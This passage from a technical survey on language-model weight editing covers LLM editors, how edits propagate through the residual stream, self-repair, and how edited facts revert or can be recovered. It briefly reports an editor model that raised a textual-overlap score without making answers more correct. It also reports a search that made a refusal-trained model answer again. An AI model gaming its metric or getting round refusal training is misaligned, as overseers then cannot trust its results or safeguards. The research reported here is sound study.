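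On a few tasks, the edits achieved more than the model could learn from examples. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Gemini computed the length and last letter of every vocabulary token from its spelling and wrote the results into the weights. The edited model gave the right word length every time, compared with 85.7 percent for in-context learning, and the right last letter 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent. These edits changed billions of weights. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the word-length edit was only 16.2 percent accurate.

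### Whether the editor has to be a language model

Yao (2026) argues in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* that a fixed program can make edits of this kind. Yao's pipeline has four steps.

1. It computes statistics for every weight matrix, such as the ratio of the largest weight to the median, and records hidden states for good and bad outputs.
2. It picks the matrix or layer that stands out most.
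3. It applies a standard operation, such as clipping extreme weights, removing a direction, rescaling features or fitting a new output matrix by least squares.
4. It tests the result on separate examples and restores the old weights if the edit does not help.

In 18 trials with hidden faults in an image model, the program chose the right operation 15 times. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, choosing from the same operations, was right six times. The program also reduced loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B. With limits of just over a thousand tokens, it raised accuracy from 14.1 to 52.3 percent on GSM8K and from 9.6 to 29.6 percent on MATH-500.

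These trials did not include a frontier editor such as Astra, so they do not show that the program beats the best language models. The faults also suited the program, which had a matching operation for five of the six types and made no edit for the sixth, a planted backdoor. Yao designed the program's operations for loops after other researchers had described the problem. One of these operations adjusts the same decay parameter that the 27B model changed in its best session. The objection is convincing for a known fault with a clear signature, such as a single matrix that is far too large. Clipping took Yao's program under three seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model.

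A program without a language model does less well when someone first has to work out what kind of edit would help. Skianis and Likas wrote a script that automatically builds the neuron the editors usually add. It nearly matched the editors on antonyms and capitals but failed on translation and arithmetic, and averaged 59.2 percent. Editors that ran into the same trouble switched to another approach. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Scalpel and Brush*. Their editor, a DeepSeek model, raised a small model's score at classifying emotions from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard least-squares fit reached 0.424, but only after the editor had chosen which rows of weights to change. Nobody has yet compared an editor's search with an equally long search by a program without a language model.

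*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an editor may find a useful change by search instead of by understanding the network. Fazl Barez of Oxford University suggested in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that the editors' skill probably comes from training on earlier experiments by people. In 95 of the 138 sessions in the in-context-learning study, the editors used the research terms "task vector" or "function vector" unprompted, which fits his suggestion.

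A language model that designs edits can raise the score it is given without making the edited model's answers more correct. Koltcov and colleagues used one to increase the textual overlap between a model's solutions to differential equations and reference solutions. For one class of equations, the overlap rose by 24 to 32 percent, but the share of correct solutions did not change. The overlap rose because the edited model wrote its formulas in the notation of the reference solutions.

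## How a change in one layer travels through the rest of the network

The only immediate effect of editing one down-projection is to change the vector that its block adds to the residual stream. Every later layer then receives a changed input and may add something different. The model's answer therefore depends on what the later layers add as well as on the vector from the edited block.

### The first-order rule

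Let $F_{l+1}(x)$ be everything that the two blocks of layer $l+1$ add to a hidden state $x$, and suppose an edit has changed the state after layer $l$ from $x$ to $x+e$. For a small change, the next state is

$$x + e + F_{l+1}(x+e) \;\approx\; x + e + F_{l+1}(x) + J_{l+1}\,e .$$

The Jacobian $J_{l+1}$ is the matrix that gives the response of each output number to a small change in each input number. Subtracting the unedited state, $x + F_{l+1}(x)$, leaves the change after layer $l+1$, which is $(I + J_{l+1})\,e$. Repeating the step up to the last layer $L$ gives

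$$e^{L} \approx (I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_{l+1})\,e .$$

*CRANE* (Zhu, Pavuluri and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for a method that merges two versions of a model. When an edit changes several layers, as in MEMIT, each layer's change is multiplied by the factors of the layers above it, and the final change is the sum of the results.

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection and carries the whole change forward. But skip connections also carry forward everything the edit did not touch, including what other layers added about the old fact. Suppose eight blocks each raise the score of "Seattle" by 1. If an edit removes one block's contribution, the other seven still add 7, so the edited block has to raise the score of "Paris" by more than 7 to change the answer.

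In real models, a word's score is a sum of contributions, including large ones that cancel. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the predicted word's score into contributions from single neurons and attention channels. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted word totaled a median of seven times the net score.

When the edit is made at the subject, only the attention part of some $J$ can move the change from "Needle" to the end of the prompt, because the identity term leaves it at the same token. Attention may also move any information about Seattle that the unedited layers have added at "Needle".

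### One unit of change, twenty layers later

Small responses in the later layers can more than double an edit or remove most of it if they all have the same sign. Suppose each later layer responds only along the edited direction and adds 5 percent of the change it receives, so that $Je = 0.05\,e$. Each layer then multiplies the change by 1.05, and after 20 layers a change of length 1 has grown to $1.05^{20} = 2.65$. If each layer instead subtracts 5 percent, the change shrinks to $0.95^{20} = 0.36$.

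Without skip connections, the factors would be $J$ instead of $I+J$, and responses of 0.05 would reduce the change to $0.05^{20}$, or about $10^{-26}$, of its original size. A trained network without skip connections would have much larger responses, because otherwise no information would get through. But each layer's own computation would still have to pass the change on.

Multiplying out the factors shows where the 2.65 comes from. For three layers,

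$$(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2 + J_3J_2J_1 .$$

Each term corresponds to a path that goes through some layers and skips the rest. With 20 layers there are $2^{20}$ paths, about a million. When the responses are +0.05, the direct path, which skips every layer, contributes 1. The 20 paths through one layer contribute 1 in total, the 190 paths through two layers contribute 0.475, and the paths through three or more layers contribute 0.18. When the responses are −0.05, the paths through one layer contribute −1 in total and cancel the direct path, so the remaining 0.36 comes from paths through two or more layers.

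### The many-paths view

This way of reading a network goes back to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), a study of image classifiers. Veit, Wilber and Belongie trained a 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and then deleted one block at a time, leaving its skip connection in place. Deleting most blocks made no noticeable difference, and deleting one of the few that reduce the size of the image had only a modest effect. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

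Deleting a block from the residual network removes half the paths and leaves the other half intact, whereas VGG has only one path. The error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted or swapped more blocks, and was around 20 percent with ten of the 54 blocks deleted. They also found that almost all of the training signal came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of all paths. A network trained only on paths of about this length had an error rate of 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for ordinary training.

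Editing one block can have a larger effect than the deletion result might suggest. Deleting a block removes only what it normally writes, while an edit can make it write a much longer vector, which skip connections will carry just as reliably. The paths are also separate terms only in the first-order rule. In the full network, each block processes the sum of everything below it, and the result differs from what you would get by processing each part separately and adding the outputs.

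### How much real layers turn a change

In real models, the change does not keep its direction as it does in the example. In the DOW-KE measurements, each layer of Llama 3 8B multiplied the cosine between the change and the original vector by about 0.73. If a layer's response is at right angles to the change, this figure implies a response 0.94 times as long as the change. Real responses can therefore be far larger than 5 percent of the change's length, though most of the response may point in other directions.

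Oskin traced written vectors to the output of a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. The two lowest layers cause much of this loss because they move information about the input word into other directions. The top layer also preserves less, because it uses up content that is ready for output instead of passing it on.

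An edit can still work if later layers turn its vector a long way. Those layers may convert "this landmark is in Paris" into a different direction that makes the word "Paris" more likely, and ROME's search can use any vector that leads to the right word. Turning is more of a problem for MEMIT, which divides the change among several layers, because each layer's share has to point towards the target vector when it reaches the last edited layer.

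### Normalization and growing norms

The model rescales the stream to a standard size before each block processes it, and again before computing the final prediction. The effect of a change therefore depends on its size relative to the stream. A change of length 1 is 10 percent of a stream with a norm (length) of 10, but only 2.5 percent once the stream's norm has grown to 40.

The derivative of the rescaling step shows the same thing. For $\gamma(x) = \sqrt{d}\,x/\lVert x\rVert$, it is

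$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{xx^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

When the norm is four times as large, the same change has a quarter of the effect on the block's input. The bracket removes any part of the change that is parallel to the stream, because rescaling cancels any change in the stream's length.

Residual stream norms grow in most models that researchers have measured. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found growth of about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT-2 XL, or a factor of 4.9 over the whole range. If ROME writes a vector at layer 18 and later layers don't change it, its share of the residual stream would fall to about 36 percent of the original share by layer 41. The next table adds this growth to the earlier example.

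| Response of each layer along the change | Length after 20 layers | Share of the stream, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 2.65 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

A change thus has to grow by 4.5 percent per layer merely to keep its share.

The norm of the residual stream grows at different rates in different models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) measured it at five layers, stopping before the final ones, and found that it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. At each of these layers, the norm was 4.8 to 20.1 times larger in GPT-J and Pythia than in Llama, so the length of an edit is hard to interpret without knowing the norm of the stream it enters. Heimersheim and Turner found that the norm fell in some layers of a few models. They also found irregular growth at the first token of a text.

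They suggest that growth is a way to get rid of old information. A block receives only the rescaled stream, so it cannot directly measure an existing vector's length and would have trouble writing the exact negative needed to cancel it. Writing new vectors 4.5 percent larger is easier and makes the old ones matter less. They found support for this in GPT-2 XL, whose attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the stream, although they could not fully explain the growth.

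*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the norm of the residual stream grows rapidly across layers while the norms of the blocks' outputs grow more slowly, so each later layer changes the stream's direction less than an earlier one. An edit to a late layer in such a model has to write a vector that is large compared with that layer's usual output to change the stream's direction.

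The growth of the stream's norm can overstate how much an edit fades. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that a few dimensions of the stream have far larger values than the others. Each block rescales the stream and then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. If most of the growth is in dimensions with small factors, an edit in other dimensions fades less than its share of the norm suggests. ROME's search also compensates for fading by making its vector long enough to produce the answer.

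### A sum, but not a linear one

When an edit adds a vector $v$ at one layer, every later block receives a different input and adds something different, so the final state is not the old sum plus $v$. The feed-forward blocks and the rescaling step both respond non-linearly, and attention may draw on other tokens. People often call the residual stream linear because the final state is a sum of all the blocks' outputs, and they conclude that adding a vector should have a simple, predictable effect. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* disputes that inference. A network without skip connections can also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest, so being able to write the final state as a sum does not guarantee that an edit will have a simple effect.

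The first-order rule still holds despite this objection, because it applies only to small changes, whose effects are approximately linear, and $J$ can differ for every prompt. But the rule can fail for larger changes. For example, suppose a one-dimensional block adds $\max(0, x-1)$ to its input $x$. At $x = 0.5$, the block adds nothing and its derivative is zero, so the rule predicts that a change of 2 will remain 2. But the edited state is 2.5, so the block adds 1.5 and the change becomes 3.5. Edits to facts are often large enough for this to happen. MEMIT's usual settings for GPT-J allow a vector up to three-quarters as long as the hidden state it changes.

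Researchers have to measure how close real layers come to being linear. In Oskin's 12-layer model, a fixed linear function of the incoming state accounts for three-quarters of what a layer adds. That figure is for ordinary text and may not hold for states that an edit has pushed far from normal. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* acknowledges that adding vectors often works in practice, perhaps because skip connections make it easy for a model to learn functions that use the sum this way. It argues that researchers should judge such methods by their results rather than by appeal to the architecture.

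### Self-repair

If later layers counteract a change, the factors $I+J$ shrink it. Researchers first saw this response when they removed parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts that it could complete correctly. They replaced one attention block's output at the last token with the same block's output from another prompt, and measured the score of the model's preferred word.

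A block's direct effect is what it adds to the word's score through the skip connections. Its total effect is how much the score falls when the block's output is removed and all the later layers respond. In most layers, the measured total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a block might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. At middle layers, later blocks restored about 70 percent of the loss, so removing a contribution of 1 lowered the score by only about 0.3.

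McGrath and colleagues found two causes of this compensation. In some cases, a later attention block took over. When they removed the attention output of layer 18, the attention block of layer 20 contributed much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late feed-forward blocks were the other cause. They normally lower the score of the preferred word, but they lowered it less when the attention block's contribution was missing. At layer 23, the compensation was regular enough to explain 92 percent of the variance in how later layers changed.

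Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect outside factual prompts. They removed single attention heads from several models as the models processed up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and, for a single head, varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the layers after the head restored almost nothing, and sometimes they overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

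Part of the repair needs no backup at all. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, and the final rescaling step then divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ is the scaling factor before removal and $S'$ the factor afterwards, the correct word's score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The score then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2 percent rescaling makes up more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this step, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Much of the rest often came from a handful of neurons that normally work against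 the head. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 made up at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of the cases they examined.

### Does self-repair resist an edit?

These experiments only took something away, whereas an edit to a fact both removes what the block used to write about Seattle and adds something about Paris. The results apply directly to the removal. If the edited block helped to produce "Seattle", later layers may partly make up for the loss, and the new vector would then have to outweigh their contribution too.

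These mechanisms respond differently when an edit adds a signal instead of removing one. A backup head that acts only when a signal is missing should not respond to an extra one. Neurons that subtract a fixed fraction of any incoming signal should weaken an addition in the same proportion as they soften a removal. The rescaling step has the opposite effect from the one it has after a removal, because an added vector usually makes the stream longer, and rescaling then reduces every word's score by the same factor. This can lower the probability of "Paris" but can't put "Seattle" back in first place.

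In one experiment, Rushing and Nanda took an attention head's output and added it to the residual stream just before that same head, as if the head had already written it. Some heads then wrote less. For one head in layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, the output shrank in proportion to the amount added. Other heads wrote more, and some did either, depending on the token. So later components sometimes counteract an addition, but this test used the model's own signals, not a false fact that an editor had written.

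ROME and MEMIT succeed on nearly every edited prompt, even though later layers can counteract an edit. Their search for a target accounts for how the later layers respond, but only on the prompts used in the search. The later layers may respond differently on other prompts.

### Added context can bring back the old answer

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested edited models on such prompts. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. In the running example, the edited model would continue "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", but might continue it with "Seattle" if the prompt began with "Is the Space Needle located in Seattle?"

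They used three kinds of added text: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that states the old fact. To build their test sets, they took facts that a model already recalled correctly, edited them with ROME, MEMIT or MEND, and kept the prompts that brought back the old answer. This gave 1,011 prompts from CounterFact and 469 from ZsRE. The table shows how often, in percent, edited versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the old answer to the CounterFact prompts.

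| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Without the added text, all five methods made the new answer more probable than the old one in at least 98 percent of cases. The percentages in the table do not measure how often an edit would fail in normal use, because Xie and colleagues selected prompts that bring back the old answer. That selection cannot explain AlphaEdit's high rates, though, because they did not use AlphaEdit to choose the prompts. The ranking of the methods also depends on the model. MEMIT's edits reverted in 31 to 37 percent of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, but in 66 to 79 percent in Qwen2.5 14B.

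### Where the reversal happens

Xie and colleagues used causal tracing to find where the old answer comes back when text is added to the prompt. They ran each edited model twice, once on the plain prompt and once with the added text. They then repeated the plain run, but replaced the hidden state at one token and one layer with the corresponding state from the run with added text.

Replacing early-layer states at the subject's last token made the new answer less probable, but it remained more probable than the old answer. Replacing later-layer states at the prompt's last token made the old answer more probable than the new one. The added text therefore weakens the new fact in early layers at the subject, and the old answer becomes more probable in later layers at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to produce a word.

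Xie and colleagues checked both steps with the logit lens, a technique that multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to see which words it makes most probable. At the subject's last token, the added text made the new answer less probable, for example in layers 5 to 15. The new answer still ranked above the old one, so the early layers were not building up the old fact at that token. At the end of the prompt, feed-forward blocks lowered the old answer's probability, while some attention blocks in late layers raised it sharply. When the researchers set the output of those attention blocks to zero, the replaced states no longer made the old answer more probable than the new one.

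They then narrowed the search to individual attention heads. They selected the heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 10 percent under the logit lens, and switched them off while the model processed the longer prompts. The table shows the average probabilities of the two answers, in percent.

| Model and method | Old answer, before | Old answer, after | New answer, before | New answer, after |
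|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 57.2 | 35.6 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 56.9 | 37.4 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ROME | 57.8 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 57.5 | 32.4 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ROME | 55.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MEMIT | 55.0 | 37.3 | 13.8 | 22.2 |

The heads clearly contribute to the reversal, but they do not account for all of it. In every row, the old answer is still more probable on average after the heads are removed.

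Xie and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's output matrix into directions. In one head in layer 27 of the ROME-edited Llama, the 5 percent of directions that contributed most to the old answer were enough to place it among the top five words in 64 percent of cases, while the new answer appeared there in under 5 percent. Removing the most important 10 percent of directions lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4 to 48.6 percent and raised the new answer's from 16.1 to 22.7 percent.

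Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that the heads just copy a word from the prompt. All three kinds of added text are about the old answer, and the repetition and the question contain it, so copying would also produce outputs that favour "Seattle". A test with text that repeats a third city would help to separate the two explanations.

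Another experiment gives some evidence against copying. Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to refuse questions about certain subjects, then used an automatic search to find text that made it answer again. Late attention heads were active again, even though the search does not just insert the answer. Removing the top 10 percent of their directions lowered the old answer's probability from 54.0 to 29.0 percent. However, this is a different task, and the test had only 50 examples.

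### The old fact without a reminder

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) recovered old answers without adding any text. Self-repair had led them to ask how a change to one layer can override all the other parts of a model if several of them can supply the same fact. They hypothesized that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place and overpower it.

To test this, they looked for a set of weights in the edited matrix that every edit depends on. They used 3,000 CounterFact edits at once to train a mask that sets some of the matrix's weights to zero. The mask had to make the old answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. They then applied the same mask to edits of other facts.

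| Method and model | Weights removed (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) | Original top word restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 | 72 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 | 66 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8 | 78 | 65 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 70 | 60 |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2 percent of cases. One mask could hardly contain the old answers to facts it was never trained on, so most of that information must still have been in the model. However, the unseen facts came from the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask may have learned something about typical answers to each relation. That would help the model prefer a plausible answer, but would not often lead it to the exact original word.

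Holmov and colleagues trace the edits' success to attention. In their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal, and later attention blocks attend too much to it and pass on too little of the old fact. The output probabilities are consistent with this. GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5 percent before editing, but after editing with ROME it gave the false answers 86.6 percent. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, so that the edit had to work without those weights, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

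This agrees with the first-order rule, in which skip connections carry the old contributions forward alongside the new one. It also suggests why an edit can work for one prompt and fail for the next. The model gives the new answer only when the new signal is stronger than the old ones, and their relative strength depends on how the later layers process each prompt. Holmov and colleagues think the surviving old fact also explains why edited models often fail to apply a new fact to related questions.

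## What a change to one layer cannot express

An edit to one down-projection can outweigh what other layers add to the residual stream about the old fact, but it cannot remove it. In 2026, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* proved a limit of this kind that comes from the skip connection, which the edit does not change. Yao, also in 2026, proved another that comes from the inputs to the edited matrix, which restrict how differently the matrix can treat two prompts.

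### The skip connection stays fixed

A feed-forward block and its skip connection together compute

$$g(x) = x + W F(x),$$

where $x$ is the hidden state that enters the block, $F(x)$ is the key and $W$ is the down-projection. An edit replaces $W$ with $W+\Delta$ and leaves $F$ alone. The paper compares such edits with a general form of activation steering, which multiplies the state after the block by a matrix $I+M$ instead of adding a fixed vector:

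$$\text{edit:}\quad x + (W+\Delta)F(x), \qquad\qquad \text{steering:}\quad (I+M)x + (I+M)W F(x).$$

Suppose someone wants the layer to compute $Ax + BF(x)$ for two matrices of their choice. An edit can produce any $B$, but $A$ has to be the identity. Steering can produce any $A$, but then $B$ has to be $AW$, because the same matrix multiplies both terms. Using both gives

$$(I+M)x + (I+M)(W+\Delta)F(x),$$

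which equals the target if $M = A - I$ and $\Delta = A^{-1}B - W$. This works whenever $A$ has an inverse, as almost all matrices do. (The published proof inverts $A-I$ at this step, a slip that does not affect the conclusion.)

In the simplest example, $x$ is a single number, $W=1$, and $F$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero.

| | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
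| Original layer | −1 | 2 |
| Edit that sets W to w | −1 | 1 + w |
| Steering by a factor β | −β | 2β |
| Both | −β | β(1 + w) |

At $x=-1$ the key is zero, so the output stays at −1 whatever $W$ is. Steering alone can change it, but always keeps the two outputs in the ratio −1 to 2. Doubling the input, which gives outputs of −2 and 2, requires both changes ($\beta = 2$ and $w = 0$). Adding a constant (a bias) to the block's output would also change the −1, but it would shift every other output by the same amount.

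The theorem assumes that $x$ is not a linear function of the key. If the block had a second neuron that computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, this assumption would fail, because $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. An edit could then double the skip term or cancel it. In real blocks, which have thousands of neurons, the hidden state may be close to a linear function of the key. It cannot be exactly linear for every input, because the model rescales the hidden state before computing the key. The states $x$ and $2x$ therefore have the same key, and no matrix can map one key to both states.

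This matters for edits that remove a behaviour. Steering with $M = -vv^{\top}$ removes the direction $v$ from everything in the stream at that point, including what earlier layers wrote, which a ProFS edit leaves in place. To match this, a weight edit would have to apply the projection to every matrix that writes into the stream up to that point, including the token embeddings.

### How much of the output the edited matrix supplies

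The same paper measured the feed-forward output in a Llama 3.2 model on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. Depending on the layer, the output vector was 40 to 70 percent as long as the vector for the full state after the block. The paper infers from this that steering the feed-forward output covers at most 70 percent of the change that fine-tuning makes.

That doesn't follow from a ratio of lengths. If the feed-forward output has length 0.7 and the rest of the state is at right angles to it with length 0.71, the total has length 1, so the two percentages do not add up to 100. The ratio also describes the block's output before editing, and an edited matrix can write a much longer vector. The measurement does show that a large part of the state comes from outside the block, at least in this model.

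For small changes, editing and steering are nearly interchangeable. In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) multiply a trained weight change by a strength $s$ and approximate its effect on each hidden state using the derivative at $s=0$. They prove that the error is at most a constant times $s^2$. The derivative varies from prompt to prompt, so they average it to get one steering vector for all prompts, which adds a second error.

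If the two methods can express different functions, training both should work better than training either alone. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* tests this by combining steering with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix frozen and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices, whose width is called the rank. At first the combination gained little, because early in training both parts respond to the same errors and learn the same directions. The paper therefore forces the two parts to write in perpendicular directions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

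| Model | Test | LoRA, rank 8 | Steering | Both, perpendicular | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 31.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 31.2 |
| | BoolQ | 84.7 | 86.2 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| | Winogrande | 57.0 | 52.4 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GSM8K | 22.6 | 21.6 | 24.4 | 23.8 |
| | BoolQ | 84.7 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| | Winogrande | 51.4 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 37.6 | 37.3 | 38.8 | 38.3 |
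| | BoolQ | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| | Winogrande | 84.6 | 82.5 | 83.5 | 83.0 |

The paper's advertised gain of up to 3.8 points is over rank-8 LoRA, for Llama on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The gain there is 0.1 points over rank-16 LoRA, which has about as many trainable parameters as the combination (0.90 percent of the model, against 0.79 percent for the combination). Across the nine rows, the combination beats rank-16 LoRA five times, ties once and loses three times, with one of those losses by five points.

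We can conclude little from these results about editing a single layer, because the experiments trained all the layers. A weight change in one layer alters the $x$ that enters the next, so the skip term is no longer fixed. Steering alone, at rank 8 and after every block, came within 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. The paper attributes this to the location of the steering. But ReFT, an earlier steering method that also acts on the residual stream, fell 2.8 to 10.9 points short with the same number of parameters, so something other than the location must matter too.

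### The frozen-span bound

Yao asks a different question: given the inputs that reach a linear layer, how close can any edit bring its outputs to the ones an editor wants? Let the columns of $K$ be the layer's keys for $N$ prompts, and let the columns of $V$ be the wanted outputs. If all earlier weights stay fixed, then

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \lVert (W+\Delta)K - V \rVert_F^2 \;=\; \lVert V(I - \Pi) \rVert_F^2,$$

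where $\Pi$ is the projection onto the span of the rows of $K$. For a layer with a bias, $K$ gets one more row, consisting of ones.

Each row of $K$ lists the values of one input number across all the prompts. Each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, so its values across the prompts form a weighted sum of the rows of $K$, and a suitable $\Delta$ can produce any such sum. The closest of these sums to a row of $V$ is that row's projection onto the span of the rows of $K$. The difference between the row and its projection is the smallest error that any edit to this layer can leave. Edits with extra restrictions, such as a low rank, can do no better and may do worse.

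Suppose two prompts have the same key and the editor wants an output of 0 for one and 1 for the other. Any edited matrix returns the same number $y$ for both, so the squared error is $y^2 + (1-y)^2$. Its minimum is 0.5, at $y = 0.5$. In the formula, the rows of $K$ span only the direction $(1,1)$. The projection of the target $(0,1)$ onto this direction is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the remainder, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has a squared length of 0.5.

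ROME's keys identify only the subject, so no edit to the matrix it edits can make that matrix output one vector at "Needle" for a question about the tower's city and a different one for a question about its height.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives a formula of the same form for how well steering after the block can imitate steering of the feed-forward output. The inputs are now the states after the block, and the error is again the part of the target outside their span.

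### Writing one fact, and keeping the others

The bound is zero if the keys are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are no more prompts than numbers in a key. For a single fact, any nonzero key is enough, which helps explain why ROME can write a fact into almost any layer.

The fixed skip connection does not limit the edit on so few prompts either. If the matrix can return any vector for each key, it can return one that cancels $x$ and adds something else. The two limits restrict what a layer can do across many inputs at once.

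An edit with a bound of zero can still require a large weight change. For example, two keys might differ only by a short vector $\varepsilon u$, where $u$ has length 1. If the output change has to be 0 for one key and 1 for the other, then $\Delta u = 1/\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the weight change must have a norm of at least 100. This will also greatly change the output for any other key with a component along $u$.

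The bound also rises above zero once the edit must preserve some of the layer's existing outputs, because each protected key counts as another prompt. In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, the matrix initially returns each key unchanged, and the edit should change the value of $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$. Suppose the values of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ should stay the same. Since $(1,1)$ is the sum of those two keys, any matrix that preserves both values must still return $(1,1)$ for it, not $(3,1)$. The smallest possible total squared error is $4/3$, which comes from moving each protected value by $2/3$ and leaving the edited value $2/3$ short of its target.

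This is usually the case in practice, which is why AlphaEdit has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. An edit then unavoidably changes some of the layer's other outputs, and editing methods differ in how they distribute that change.

### Tests of the bound

Yao tested the bound on a task with a known obstacle. Each of three patches in an image carries a bit, $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct label is the product of the bits. In the simpler case of two bits, there are four possible images. The first bit takes the values $(1,1,-1,-1)$ on them, the second takes $(1,-1,1,-1)$, and the labels are $(1,-1,-1,1)$. The labels are perpendicular to both lists of bit values and to a constant. So if the last layer receives only sums of features that each depend on one patch, the projection of the labels onto those inputs is zero, and the best linear fit predicts 0 for every image.

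ResNet-18 is an image classifier that averages features over the picture before its last layer. A least-squares fit of that layer alone scored 49.1 percent, no better than guessing, while fine-tuning the whole network scored 100 percent. In a small vision transformer, where attention can combine distant patches, the same one-layer fit scored 100 percent. So what a change to one layer can achieve depends heavily on what the earlier layers compute.

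Another experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Yao tried to teach Qwen3-8B about 16 invented entities, then asked about them in sentences with a different structure. Fitting only the output matrix scored 0 percent, while LoRA scored 43.8 percent. Yao attributes this to the frozen span. But the last hidden state has thousands of numbers, and 16 entities with a few wordings each would probably give linearly independent inputs. An output matrix that answers all of those prompts should then exist, but the fit didn't find it. The fit failed to generalize from one wording to another, which the bound does not address.

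With 32 CounterFact facts, the same one-matrix fit succeeded on 87.5 percent of edits and preserved 90.6 percent of neighbouring answers. LoRA succeeded on all 32 edits, but it preserved only 53.1 percent of neighbouring answers and raised perplexity to 58.8, compared with 5.0 for the fit. Thirty-two facts are again too few for the bound to explain the 12.5 percent of edits that failed, so restrictions built into the fit are the more likely cause.

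Changing several layers had a clearer advantage when repairing a damaged model. Yao added noise to every layer of DINOv2, an image model with 87 million parameters. Fitting the last layer then gave 48.2 percent accuracy, while LoRA across the layers gave 70.3 percent.

### From the layer's output to the model's answer

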